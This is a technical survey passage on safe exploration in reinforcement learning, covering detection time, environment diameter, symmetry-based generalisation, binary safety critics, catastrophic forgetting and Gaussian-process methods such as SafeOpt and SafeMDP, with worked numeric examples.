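With trajectory access, the agent can try only the actions available in its current state. In the sledge example, an agent that starts at the summit and happens to walk down first stays in the valley for ever. It never learns that riding is unsafe, so its detection time is infinite, but its exposure is zero.

Even an agent that can return may take a very long time to reach some states. Suppose a corridor has 20 states with two actions in each. One action leads to the next state and the other sends the agent back to the start, but the agent doesn't know which is which. A room at the far end has a harmless action and an unsafe one that causes damage one time in ten. Both return the agent to the start.

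An agent that acts at random gets through the corridor about once in a million (2²⁰) attempts. Each passage takes 2.1 million steps on average, because most attempts fail early. Once in the room, the agent picks the unsafe action half the time and needs to try it ten times to see damage, so detection takes about 42 million steps. With query access, detection would take 420 queries. In both cases, expected exposure by the end is ten, and there is one damage event.

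After a million steps, there is a 62 per cent chance that the agent has never entered the room. In that case, its safety record is perfect, but it has learned nothing about the room. If the designer later rewards it for getting through the corridor, it will start visiting the room regularly and be exposed to the danger there.

Random exploration causes the delay in this example. An agent that remembered where each action led would try an unknown action in each new state. If that action sent it back, it would return to the same state and take the other one. It would reach the room within 230 steps. Each later visit would take only 20 steps, so it would probably find the unsafe action within a thousand steps.

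No such strategy helps if progress through the corridor depends only on chance. Suppose that in every state, either action moves the agent forward with probability one half and otherwise sends it back to the start. Every policy then takes 2.1 million steps on average to get through, so the environment causes the delay.

In the robot experiment by Castellano and colleagues, the robot started from random places, so it didn't have to find its own way to distant positions. This gave it something close to query access. A real robot that always starts from its charging station would learn about those positions more slowly.

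### What diameter measures

Researchers use the diameter to distinguish between these two kinds of delay. For each pair of states, some policy gets from the first to the second in the fewest steps on average, and the diameter $D$ is the largest of these averages. The first corridor has a diameter of 20, even though random exploration takes 2.1 million steps. The unreliable corridor has a diameter of about 2.1 million. If $D$ is finite, the environment is called communicating, meaning the agent can get from any state to any other.

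Tarbouriech, Valko and colleagues (2020), in *A Provably Efficient Sample Collection Strategy for Reinforcement Learning*, use the diameter to turn methods that need query access into methods that don't. The original method says how many samples it wants from each pair, and a second algorithm, GOSPRL, goes and collects them. GOSPRL treats every state that still needs samples as a goal. It plans the shortest route to one of them under an optimistic estimate of the transition probabilities, follows the route and updates the estimate. To collect $B$ samples in total, it takes roughly

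$$BD+D^{3/2}|\mathcal S|^2|\mathcal A|$$

steps, up to constants and logarithms. The first term is the cost of travelling, and the second covers learning the way around. Tarbouriech and colleagues also prove that in some environments no method can avoid travelling costs of about this size.

This, combined with the learner that stores transitions, gives a finite detection time without query access. Trying each of the $n$ pairs $\log(n/\delta)/\rho$ times is enough to find every unsafe pair with probability $1-\delta$. For the first corridor, with its room, 68 tries of each of the 42 pairs are enough for 95 per cent confidence. With $D$ = 20, the formula gives about 136,000 steps, most of them spent learning the way around. That is many more than the corridor needs, but about 300 times fewer than random exploration takes.

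Learning to be safe is harder when the shortest route to an untested pair leads through pairs that the agent already knows to be unsafe. Each trip along that route adds exposure, but avoiding it may put some states out of reach and make the diameter of the part the agent can still use larger or even infinite. An agent that cannot reach some states cannot find every unsafe pair, but the pairs it misses do no harm as long as it never goes to those states.

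### Recent results without a simulator

Several recent papers reduce how much travelling between states slows learning when the aim is to find a policy with a high average reward per step. In *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL*, Zurek and Chen (2025) reached the best possible rate with a simulator and left other forms of access to the environment for future work. In *Learning Policy from a Single Trajectory in Average-Reward Markov Decision Process*, Lee, Ryu and Aggarwal (2026) gave what they describe as the first finite-sample guarantees from a single trajectory in weakly communicating environments, where the agent can travel between any two states except those it eventually leaves for good under every policy.

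Wang (2026), in *Average-Reward Policy Identification from a Single Continuing Trajectory*, compares learning with query access to learning from a single trajectory. With query access, the number of samples needed to find a policy within $\eta$ of the best grows like $|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|D/\eta^2$ in the worst case. Earlier bounds for a single trajectory had an extra factor of up to $D$. Wang removes that factor and proves that, for a broad class of environments and at high accuracy, a single trajectory needs no more samples than query access, up to logarithmic factors.

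The improvement comes from sampling each state in proportion to how often the agent visits it, rather than sampling all states equally. Wang gives an example with two states, one of which the agent visits on about one step in a hundred. If half of the samples have to come from that state, each sample takes about 50 steps on average. With proportional sampling, each takes one step. The agent doesn't need to know as much about rarely visited states because they contribute little to the average reward.

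At zero tolerance, an agent cannot save time in this way, because it has to see a revealing transition for each unsafe pair, however long it takes to get there. But it doesn't need to know the diameter in advance. Wang's method works without it, and *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) also reaches the best possible diameter-based rate without it.

### When one observation covers many pairs

If pairs resemble each other, the agent can learn about many of them from one observation. Symmetry is the simplest case. In a square room with a square obstacle in the middle, a quarter turn or a reflection changes nothing that matters. A pair and its rotated and reflected copies form an orbit, and all of them are equally safe. *Reinforcement Learning Using known Invariances* (2025) shows that the relevant size of the problem is then the number of orbits instead of the number of pairs. *Sample Complexity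 of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives upper and lower bounds that depend on the symmetry.

A square room has eight such symmetries, counting the one that leaves everything in place. If the robot's room were fully symmetric, its 28,224 pairs would fall into about 3,500 orbits. The robot would also crash less, because one crash would rule out a whole orbit, and the maximum number of damage events would fall by a factor of about eight.

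Smoothness, meaning that neighbouring states behave similarly, helps little when the agent must avoid any risk of damage and observes only whether damage occurred. One damage event shows that a state-action pair has a damage probability above zero, but the probability for a neighbouring pair could still be exactly zero. Measurements are more informative. If a sensor shows that the nearest wall is 40 centimetres away, every position less than 40 centimetres from the sensor is clear of walls. Methods based on Gaussian processes, which are statistical models of smooth functions, extend measurements to nearby states in a similar way.

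In *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020) study a more flexible kind of similarity. Their example is a tightrope walker who practises on a rope a few feet off the ground before crossing between two tall buildings. The two ropes are different states, but the same movement shifts the walker by the same amount on both. The designer gives the agent a function that matches outcomes on one rope to outcomes on the other, and an upper limit Δ on the total difference between the probabilities of matched outcomes.

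The agent also knows which pairs cause immediate harm and starts with a set of pairs that are certainly safe. It has to learn which other pairs could lead to harm later. It knows a minimum τ for all non-zero transition probabilities. For each pair it has to judge without trying, Roderick and colleagues assume that it can practise on a safe pair with Δ no larger than τ/4. An outcome that is possible for the untried pair then has a probability of at least 3τ/4 for the safe pair, whereas an impossible one has at most τ/4. With enough practice, the agent can therefore identify every possible outcome of the untried pair before trying it.

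The agent adds a new pair to its safe set only if it has also found a safe way back. With high probability, it never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs, and it behaves nearly optimally on all but a limited number of steps. In two test environments, a grid of islands and a simple platform game, it never reached an unsafe state. Three standard methods that used the same analogies to learn faster, but not to stay safe, reached between 83 and 5,016 unsafe states on average.

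The proof also requires that the agent can travel between safe states in a reasonable time. In a corridor of $n$ states, the travel time grows exponentially with $n$ if the agent tends to drift backwards, or if failures send it back to the start, as in the unreliable corridor. Roderick and colleagues write that the requirement fails only in contrived cases, but their example is a random walk that is equally likely to go forwards or backwards, which crosses the corridor in a reasonable time of about $n^2$ steps.

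### When the assumed similarity is wrong

If the agent uses a false analogy to rule out state-action pairs, it loses safe actions. Suppose only one corner of the symmetric room has a loose floor tile. After one accident there, the agent would also avoid the same spot in the other three corners, and in a narrow room this might leave it with no route to its goal.

The error is more dangerous if the agent uses the analogy to declare pairs safe. Suppose the high rope sways in the wind, so that each step carries a 5 per cent chance of a fall, while the practice rope carries none. The designer has set Δ to zero, so the agent concludes from the practice rope that crossing is safe. Over 20 steps, it has a 64 per cent chance of falling. More practice on the low rope would only make the agent more certain of its conclusion. Roderick and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover this case, because it assumes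 that the designer's limit on Δ is correct.

*Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (2025) proposes using symmetry only where it holds. A gate assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each state-action pair. The agent relies on the symmetric model when the number is 0 and on the true behaviour of the environment when it is 1. If the gate correctly identifies where the symmetry fails, the resulting values stay close to the true ones. For a safety learner, though, the evidence that a symmetry fails may itself be an accident, such as stepping on a loose tile. A designer who wants to prevent even that first accident has to know where the symmetry fails before the agent starts.

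## Do the guarantees hold with continuous states and neural networks?

The number of damage events is limited because the agent deletes a state-action pair after each one, and there are finitely many pairs. A real robot's position and speed vary continuously, so it has infinitely many pairs and will almost never meet exactly the same one twice. Deleting the pair that caused a crash then doesn't prevent a nearly identical crash, since a position a millimetre away belongs to a different pair that is still allowed. The agent has to generalise from each crash to similar states.

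### What a grid costs

The simplest way to handle continuous states is to divide the state space into cells and treat each cell as one state, as in the journal paper's robot experiment. The robot's state had only three dimensions, but the grid had 3,528 cells. A drone needs about twelve dimensions, for its position, its orientation and how fast both are changing. With 20 values per dimension, its grid would have 20¹², or about 4 × 10¹⁵, cells. If the drone had eight actions and could try a million cell-action pairs a second, trying each pair once would take more than a thousand years.

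A coarse grid also loses safe states. If an action causes a crash from one corner of a cell, the agent deletes that action for the whole cell, and the barrier update can then spread the loss to other cells. Smaller cells reduce the loss, but halving their width in $n$ dimensions multiplies their number by $2^n$, a factor of 8 for the robot and 4,096 for the drone.

Strong, Kashani and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing provably invariant sets via stochastically sampled data*, use small cells only where they need them. They look for an invariant set, a region that a system never leaves once inside. Their system has no actions and no noise, and it has a known Lipschitz constant $L$, so two states a distance $r$ apart have successors at most $Lr$ apart.

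The algorithm starts with the whole permitted region as its candidate set. For each cell, it looks up the nearest recorded state and that state's successor. Suppose $L$ is 2 and every point of the cell is within 0.1 of the recorded state. The system then moves from any of those points to somewhere within 0.2 of the recorded successor. The algorithm keeps the cell if that whole neighbourhood lies inside the candidate set and drops the cell if the neighbourhood lies entirely outside. Otherwise it splits the cell into $2^n$ smaller ones, down to a minimum size, and drops any cells still undecided at that size. When a full pass changes nothing, the remaining set is invariant.

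The minimum size ensures that this takes finitely many steps, and the result holds for every state in the set, not only the recorded ones. But the set can be empty if the data are sparse or $L$ is large. Strong and colleagues also acknowledge that the $2^n$-way split limits the method to systems with few dimensions. The finite number here also counts steps of computation and does not measure how much harm occurred during data collection.

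### Safety critics and the binary Bellman equation

Neural networks can handle continuous states without a grid. A safety critic is a learned function, usually a network, that predicts for each state and action whether the agent can still avoid failure afterwards. It does the same job as the barrier table, but updating it after one crash also changes its predictions for similar states.

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, study critics whose only values are 0 (the agent can still avoid failure) and 1 (it cannot). States are continuous, the agent chooses from a finite list of actions, and each action $a$ in state $s$ has one certain outcome $s'$. Let $i(s)$ be 1 if $s$ is a failure state and 0 otherwise. The correct values $b^*$ satisfy the binary Bellman equation:

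$$b^*(s,a)=i(s)+(1-i(s))\min_{a'}b^*(s',a').$$

The right-hand side is a logical OR. A pair is unsafe if the agent has already failed, or if every action in the next state is unsafe. Applying the equation to each successive state extends the OR over all future time steps.

Ordinary reinforcement learning relies on the discount factor to make repeated updates converge. With γ = 0.9, if two value functions differ by at most 1, they differ by at most 0.9 after one update, so repeated updates lead to the same answer from any starting point. An update with this property is called a contraction. The binary update is not a contraction. If one critic outputs 0 everywhere and another outputs 1 everywhere, the update changes neither outside the failure region, so they remain as far apart as before.

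The equation can therefore have several solutions. Suppose an agent might be in either of two rooms with no door between them. In each room it can stand still or jump into a pit, which counts as failure. Jumping always has the value 1. Standing still leads back to the same state, so the equation only requires its value to equal itself, which both 0 and 1 satisfy. This gives four solutions, in which both rooms are safe, only the first is, only the second is, or neither is.

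Castellano and colleagues prove that every solution except "everything is unsafe" describes a set in which the agent can stay safe forever. For a solution $b$, let $C$ be the set of states in which at least one action has the value 0. If $b(s,a)=0$, both terms on the right of the equation must be 0, so $s$ is not a failure state and $s'$ is also in $C$. An agent that starts in $C$ and takes only actions with the value 0 therefore stays in $C$ and never fails. Conversely, if some action leads from a non-failure state into $C$, the equation gives that action the value 0, so the state was already in $C$. Therefore, no state outside $C$ can reach it without failing first.

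The theorem rules out solutions that label an unsafe state as safe, but it allows solutions that miss some safe states. For example, a solution that labels only the first room as safe satisfies the theorem, even though an agent in the second room could also stay safe by standing still.

### Training the critic

A barrier table avoids the "everything is unsafe" solution by starting with zeros. This doesn't work for a network, because each training step can change its predictions everywhere. Castellano and colleagues therefore give the network some pairs known to be safe, such as those near a balanced position, and report that this helps prevent it from marking everything as unsafe.

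The network first learns to give these pairs the value 0. The agent then runs some episodes, choosing at random among the actions that the network rates as safe, and stores the transitions. It labels each transition using the right-hand side of the binary equation, adds those labelled unsafe to the training data, and trains the network until it predicts every label correctly. Training changes the network, which may change some of the labels, so the agent recomputes them and repeats the process until the network's predictions match the recomputed labels.

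The theorem requires the equation to hold at every state, but training checks it only at stored transitions, so a network that passes the check might still be wrong elsewhere. The check also misses some errors at the stored transitions. The training data contain only known safe pairs and pairs labelled unsafe, so nothing corrects the network if it wrongly marks another safe pair as unsafe. The paper gives no finite-time bound on the number of failures or on how long learning takes.

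Castellano and colleagues tested the method on a simulated inverted pendulum, a rod that the agent must keep from falling past the horizontal by applying one of five torques. The agent trained its network, which had two hidden layers of 256 units, after every ten episodes of up to 200 steps each. Across five random seeds, it failed less often during training than an agent with a discounted critic (γ = 0.9999). After training, it had a safety rate of almost 100 per cent when it chose at random among the actions its critic allowed. The discounted critic matched this only with a strict threshold that left the agent fewer actions to choose from.

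The two agents also explored differently, which may explain part of the gap in training failures. According to the published settings, the comparison agent's exploration factor fell only from 0.95 to 0.57 during training. If this was the usual probability of taking a random action, that agent chose more than half of its moves at random, without using its critic.

### What discounting does to the boundary

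Fisac and others introduced the discounted critic in 2019. It learns from a safety margin $\ell(s)$, such as the distance to the nearest wall, which is negative in failure states. When each action has a certain outcome, its values satisfy

$$Q(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(s)+\gamma\min\Bigl\{\ell(s),\ \max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Bigr\}.$$

The factor γ makes the update a contraction, so in a finite table it converges to a single solution from any starting point. The designer treats a pair as safe if its value is at least 0, but the resulting set differs from the true safe set. Suppose an agent will crash in $k$ steps whatever it does, and the margin is 1 until the crash and −1 from then on. The value is $1-2\gamma$ one step before the crash, $1-2\gamma^2$ two steps before, and $1-2\gamma^k$ $k$ steps before. This is positive once $\gamma^k$ is below one half. With γ = 0.99, the critic therefore classifies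 a state as safe even when a crash is unavoidable, provided the crash is at least 69 steps away.

A larger γ lets the critic detect the crash from further away but slows learning. With γ = 0.9999, the critic fails to detect the crash only if the crash is more than 6,900 steps away, but halving the remaining error in the values takes more than 6,900 rounds of updates.

The exact solution errs only in this direction, because its value is never negative if the agent can keep its margin at or above zero forever. Designers compensate by requiring a value above some positive threshold, which also rules out harmless states. For γ = 0.99, a threshold that detects crashes up to 100 steps away has to be above 0.27. The agent would then avoid a corridor in which the margin never exceeds 0.2, even if it could drive there forever without touching a wall.

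### Discounted critics in vision-language-action models

*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) applies the discounted critic to vision-language-action models, which are large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. During training, the model learns from the task reward alone when the critic rates its chosen action as safe, and otherwise learns only to raise its safety value. To estimate the margin, Tayal and Nambi use a separate vision-language model to rate each camera image on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is, and calibrate the ratings with one safe-or-unsafe label per episode.

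The table compares the new method with SafeVLA, an earlier method that penalises average harm. Success means reaching the goal without a violation, and cost is the average safety cost per episode. Each figure comes from 200 test episodes.

| Task | Success, SafeVLA | Success, ShieldVLA | Cost, SafeVLA | Cost, ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car | 22% | 32% | 2.66 | 1.30 |
| Wheeled robot | 34% | 54% | 14.6 | 6.90 |
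| Household navigation | 59% | 68% | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Household fetching | 34% | 49% | 8.98 | 5.50 |
| Robot arm | 34% | 45% | 13.4 | 3.50 |

Success rates rose by 13 percentage points on average. Tayal and Nambi report an average cost reduction of 57 per cent, but in their own figures the five reductions average 47 per cent, and the total cost across the tasks fell by 55 per cent. Violations remained in all five tasks.

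They also tried replacing the graded margin with a signal that showed only whether a collision had occurred. This lowered the cost from 6.90 to 2.80 for the wheeled robot and from 3.50 to 1.20 for the robot arm, but success fell to 31 and 25 per cent. The critic intervened too early because the signal gave no warning as the robot approached an obstacle. In the fetching task, success rose to 60 per cent and the cost rose to 7.14.

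With a discount, the sign of the critic's value is not a necessary and sufficient test of safety, although Tayal and Nambi describe it as one. The example of the distant crash shows why. Their version also averages over possible next states, so a 99 per cent chance of a comfortable margin can outweigh a 1 per cent chance of a crash. The costs they report come from tests after training, so they measure how safe the finished models are, but not how many collisions the models caused while learning or whether the collisions stopped.

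### Dangers that a network forgets

In a table, a mark against an unsafe pair is permanent. A network uses the same weights for all its predictions, so training on new data can overwrite what it learned earlier, which is called catastrophic forgetting. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) shows that this forgetting can make an agent repeat the same fatal mistakes for as long as it keeps learning.

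A successful agent stops visiting dangerous states, so its memory of recent experience fills up with safe ones. The network's predictions of danger then drift, and the agent eventually returns to the dangerous states. A larger penalty for failing doesn't help once the failures have dropped out of the memory. Keeping every experience only delays the problem. If 100 of a million stored states are dangerous and the network trains on 32 at a time, only about one update in 300 includes a dangerous state, and that fraction shrinks as the memory grows.

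Lipton and colleagues demonstrate this with a game in which a player walks left or right on a hill. The player earns more at higher positions but dies by stepping off either end. A standard deep Q-network, which is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table, soon learned to avoid the edge. With further training, it switched to always walking uphill and fell off. On a second task, balancing a pole on a cart, failures settled at a constant rate, so their total grows in proportion to time. This is much worse than the logarithmic growth of the earlier agent whose risk shrank like $1/t$.

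The proposed remedy is a second network, the fear model, which predicts the probability that a catastrophe will follow within a set number of steps. Half of its training examples come from a separate, permanent store of the states that preceded past catastrophes. The agent multiplies the predicted probability by a constant and subtracts the result from the value it is learning. In the hill game, every agent with a fear model stopped dying within 14 runs. An agent that replayed catastrophes more often but had no fear model did no better than the standard one.

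The warning also has to come early enough. With a short warning period, the agent in the pole task survived for millions of steps in some runs but failed many times in others, because the fear model reacted only in the last five moves, when it was too late to recover. Lipton and colleagues therefore extended the warning period to 20 steps. In the video game Seaquest, agents with a fear model scored more points but died about as often as before. Enough reward can outweigh the fear penalty, as it can any other penalty.

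The hill game also shows that a strict zero-tolerance rule is awkward in continuous spaces. Each step includes unbounded, normally distributed noise, so even a player in the middle of the hill has some chance of falling off on the next move. That would take noise of about 49 standard deviations, which will never happen in practice, but a correct barrier function would still mark every state as unsafe.

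The binary critic could forget in the same way. Its memory in the pendulum experiment held 50,000 transitions. If the memory discards the oldest transitions when full, as is usual, a failure can disappear from the training data after 250 full-length episodes.

### Finite counts in continuous spaces

A finite limit on mistakes is still possible in a continuous space if each mistake rules out a region of at least some fixed size. *Model-free Learning of Regions of Attraction via Recurrent Sets* (Shen, Bichuch and Mallada, 2022) uses this idea to find states from which a system settles at a stable resting point. It looks for a recurrent set, which the system may leave as long as it always comes back. An invariant set, which the system never leaves, is harder to approximate because part of an invariant set need not be invariant. Under mild conditions, every state in a recurrent set around the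 resting point leads there.

Their simplest method starts with a large ball around the resting point. It picks a random state in the ball and follows the system for up to $k$ steps. If the system doesn't return to the ball, that state is a counter-example, and the method shrinks the ball until its edge is a distance ε inside that state. Each counter-example therefore reduces the radius by at least ε, although the slice it removes contains infinitely many states. If the ball becomes too small, the method doubles $k$ and starts again. Shen and colleagues bound the total number of counter-examples by

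$$\frac{\bar b}{\varepsilon}\log_2\bar k,$$

where $\bar b$ is the initial radius and $\bar k$ is a number of steps that is long enough for the system to return. The formula leaves out the round before the first doubling. If one step is enough, it gives zero, although the first ball may well be too large. Adding 1 to the logarithm, rounded up, repairs this apart from at most one extra counter-example per round.

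In a two-dimensional test, the method needed only 14 counter-examples with a single ball, but it took 7,024 samples to find them. More flexible shapes, which fitted the true region better, needed up to 370 counter-examples and 46,819 samples. The bound doesn't cover the number of samples. Shen and colleagues prove only that the method will eventually find any remaining counter-example, with probability one. They stopped the experiment once the set excluded every bad point on a test grid they had checked beforehand. A user who didn't already know which points were bad could not use this stopping rule. The method also needs to be able to start the system from any chosen state, which is a form of query access.

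Recurrence alone doesn't limit how far the system strays between visits, so *Stability Analysis and Data-driven Verification via Recurrent Lyapunov Functions* (2026) also requires the system to return within a fixed time τ. Liu and Mallada (2025), in *Recurrent Control Barrier Functions*, use this stricter condition to avoid failure in systems that an agent controls. They follow trajectories from finitely many starting points and use each trajectory to certify a neighbourhood of its starting point, so a designer can accept a smaller safe set to reduce computation.

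Because the agent may leave the set for up to τ, the set must be far enough from danger. Liu and Mallada require that from every state in the set, *some* control avoids failure for time τ, and conclude that any control that keeps returning to the set is safe. This condition is too weak. Suppose a car on a straight track can move at up to one metre per second, the set runs from 0 to 1 metre, and there is a hazard between 1.1 and 1.2 metres. With τ equal to one second, the condition holds because the car can stand still. But the car could also drive from the edge of the set into the hazard and back in less than half a second. The proof works if *no* control can reach the hazard from the set within τ, so in this example the hazard must be more than a metre from the set.

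## Can an agent learn without a single unsafe event?

An agent can avoid every unsafe event only if it knows something about the dangers before it starts. Suppose it has to pull one of two levers on a machine. The left lever causes damage in one version of the machine and the right lever does in the other, and the agent cannot see which version it faces. If it pulls the left lever first with probability $p$, it causes damage with probability $p$ in one version and $1-p$ in the other. At least one of these probabilities is $1/2$ or more, so no learning method is safe in both versions. If there are $K$ levers and only one is harmless, the probability of damage in the worst version is at least $1-1/K$.

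A third lever that the agent knows to be harmless would prevent the first accident, but the agent could pull that lever forever without learning anything about the other two. The agent also needs a link between what it can observe safely and the actions it has not tried. At zero tolerance, the damage signal cannot provide this link, because it is 0 after every safe action. Most of the methods below instead measure something that varies by degree, such as the steepness of the ground, or observe where the system moves. Analogies between states can also provide the link, and a human overseer can replace prior knowledge.

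### Expanding a safe set

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) studies an agent that chooses from a finite list of settings. Each setting $x$ has an unknown value $f(x)$, which the agent measures with some noise. The agent aims to make this value as high as possible without ever choosing a setting whose value is below a threshold $h$. The paper assumes that $f$ is smooth and that the agent starts from a setting known to be safe. In one application, the settings are electrode configurations for stimulating an injured spinal cord, and the value is the muscle response.

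The designer supplies at least one safe setting and a Lipschitz constant $L$, which limits how much $f$ can change per unit of distance. A setting $x'$ is then safe if some setting $x$ already known to be safe satisfies

$$f(x)-L\,d(x,x')\ge h,$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two.

Suppose a patient's comfort at stimulation strength $x$ is $4-x$ and must not fall below 0, so strengths up to 4 are safe. The agent knows only that strength 0 is safe and that comfort falls by at most 2 points per unit of strength. If its measurements are exact, it measures a comfort of 4 at strength 0, which certifies every strength up to 2. At strength 2 it measures 2, which certifies strengths up to 3, and measuring at 3 extends the limit to 3.5. If it can know each value only to within 0.5, it has to allow for that error and can never get past 3.5. It would also never find a second comfortable range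 that began at strength 6, because it would have to pass through unsafe strengths to get there.

The algorithm, SafeOpt, uses a Gaussian process to estimate $f$ at every setting, with a confidence interval around each estimate. It puts the lower end of the interval into the formula above. Among the certified settings that might be the best or might help certify new ones, it tries the one with the widest interval.

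Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every trial is safe and the agent eventually finds a setting within ε of the best it can reach. The number of trials this takes is at most the smallest $t$ for which

$$\frac{t}{\beta_t I_t}\ \ge\ \frac{8}{\log(1+\sigma^{-2})}\cdot\frac{|\bar R|+1}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad \beta_t=2B+300\,I_t\log^3(t/\delta).$$

Here σ is the noise level, $|\bar R|$ is the number of settings the agent could certify with perfect measurements, and $\beta_t$ sets the width of the confidence intervals. $B$ is an upper limit on the squared RKHS norm of $f$, a measure of how rough the function is relative to the chosen Gaussian process. (RKHS stands for "reproducing kernel Hilbert space".)

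$I_t$ is the information gain, the most that $t$ measurements can reveal about $f$. It is small if settings resemble each other, because the agent soon has little left to learn. For example, with ten settings, a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 1, a hundred measurements can yield up to 10 × ½ log 11, or about 12 units of information, if the settings are unrelated, but only ½ log 101, or about 2.3, if all ten have the same unknown value.

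The bound is far too loose for planning. For ten reachable settings with σ = 1, $B$ = 1, an accuracy of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, it gives at least 37 trillion trials, even with the smallest information gain possible at that prior variance. Like the detection-time bound for delayed harm, it mainly shows that the time is finite.

In practice SafeOpt learns much faster. Sui and colleagues ran it for 100 trials on each of their simulated functions and for 300 on film recommendations, where a film was "unsafe" if the user rated it below the average of all ratings. In a test based on 351 recorded stimulations of rats, it explored a large part of the reachable set. Unsafe choices were very rare, but they did occur. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) uses SafeOpt to tune the controller of a small drone, starting from one set of parameters known to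 be safe.

### Keeping a way back

SafeOpt can go straight to any setting on its list, but a rover has to drive to each new place and may be unable to leave it. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) therefore adds two conditions to the smoothness test. The rover may enter a new state only if it can reach that state in one step from its existing safe set and can return to that set through states it has certified. The paper's algorithm, SafeMDP, assumes that every action has one certain outcome and that the agent knows this outcome but not which states or moves are safe.

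Requiring a way back can exclude harmless places. In the sledge example, SafeMDP would not add the valley to its safe set because the agent could never get back to the summit.

The finite-time bound has the same form as SafeOpt's, with $|\bar R|$ in place of $|\bar R|+1$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent never enters an unsafe state, and within the stated number of measurements it explores everything it could certify at accuracy ε. The bound doesn't count the steps the agent takes between measurements.

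Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a terrain model of a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars with a steep hill and a crater. The simulated rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees. In 525 iterations, it explored over 80 per cent of the safely reachable area without attempting an unsafe move. A version without the return condition soon got stuck, and a version that ignored the slope limit crossed the edge of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe move.

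The experiment used narrower confidence intervals than the theorem requires. Turchetta and colleagues fixed $\beta_t$ at 2, so each interval extended 1.4 standard deviations either side of the estimate. According to the model, a move that only just passed the safety check would have an 8 per cent chance of breaking the limit. They also tuned the terrain model to get both safety and useful exploration, and set the limit at 25 degrees to leave a margin. The rover's lack of unsafe moves therefore shows that a tuned version can work, but it doesn't test the theorem's guarantee.

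### Exploring where return is likely

An agent that doesn't know where its actions lead may not be able to guarantee a way back. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) gives the agent a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible environment. A plan is safe at level 0.9 if an agent recalled at a random time can get home with probability at least 0.9, averaged over its belief.

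The agent has to use the same return policy in every environment it considers possible. Suppose it can jump down to a ledge with two ladders, one of which will break, but it doesn't know which. There is a way back up in either case, but the agent will choose the right ladder only half the time.

Averaging the possible environments into one is also misleading. Suppose the only way home is through a door that is either permanently open or permanently locked, with equal probability. In the averaged environment, each push opens the door with probability one half, so an agent that keeps pushing is certain to get through, although in reality it has only a one-half chance of getting home.

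Moldovan and Abbeel correct the averaged model by subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from each step. For a move that succeeds with average probability $p$ and is always either possible or impossible, the penalty is $2p(1-p)$, or 0.5 for the door. The estimated chance $v$ of getting home then satisfies

$$v=0.5\times1+0.5\,v-0.5,$$

so $v=0$. The estimate errs on the safe side, since the true chance is 0.5. Moldovan and Abbeel report that their penalty is twice as large as it needs to be in their experiments, and half the penalty gives exactly 0.5 here.

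They need such an approximation because the exact problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Their proof starts from 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each with three alternatives. They turn each condition into a stage on the agent's way home. At each stage, the agent must pass through one of three states, and it can leave a state only if the corresponding alternative is true. If every choice of values is equally likely, the agent has some chance of getting home exactly when all the conditions can hold together.

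According to the theorem, it is hard to decide whether *any* safe plan exists. But in this construction the agent can always stay safe by staying at home, so the proof instead shows that it is hard to check whether a given outing is safe. The proof also concerns the difference between no chance of return and a tiny chance, and that difference matters little to a designer who wants a safety level of 0.9.

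The approximation splits the problem into two steps that a computer can solve efficiently. The agent first finds the best return policy from every state, and then the most informative outing that keeps its estimated chance of return high enough. Moldovan and Abbeel simulated 15,000 steps on a Martian area of two square kilometres, divided into squares 20 metres wide:

| Required safety level | Reduction in uncertainty about the terrain | Planning time per step |
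|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| None | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

The unrestricted rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A safety level of 1 was impossible on this terrain.

Turchetta and colleagues point out that the safety level applies to each plan, not the whole run. The agent makes a new plan after every step and treats its current position as home. If 35 of these plans each carried an independent 2 per cent risk of leaving it unable to return, that would happen at least once in about half of all runs. Exploration also has no finite-time bound.

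### Learning a linear system safely

More specific knowledge can give a guarantee that holds with certainty. Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues (2023), in *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems*, consider a system whose state consists of $n$ numbers and moves according to

$$x_{t+1}=A\,x_t.$$

The agent doesn't know the matrix $A$, but it knows linear limits on its entries, such as a range for each. It can start the system in any state and observe the next state exactly, but both states must lie in a safe region with flat sides.

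The problem is easy when the state is a single number $x$ that must stay between −1 and 1, and each step multiplies it by an unknown $a$ between 0 and 4. Every start between −0.25 and 0.25 is safe. If the agent starts at 0.25 and observes 0.5, it knows that $a$ is 2, so starts up to 0.5 are also safe. Because the system is linear, the agent can predict the effect of a large start from a small one. But if $x$ must stay between 1 and 2 and $a$ is between 0.5 and 2, the agent can't be sure that any first start is safe. A start below 2 could lead to a state below 1, and a start above 1 could lead to a state above 2.

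An example from Ahmadi and colleagues with two numbers shows how one safe query can make another possible. Suppose the numbers are the water levels in two tanks, which must stay between 1 and 3 metres. The next levels are

$$x_1'=a_{11}x_1+a_{12}x_2,\qquad x_2'=a_{21}x_1+a_{22}x_2.$$

The agent knows that $a_{11}$ and $a_{22}$ are between 1 and 2, and that $a_{12}$ and $a_{21}$ are between 0 and 1. The true values are $a_{12}=0$ and $a_{11}=a_{21}=a_{22}=1$.

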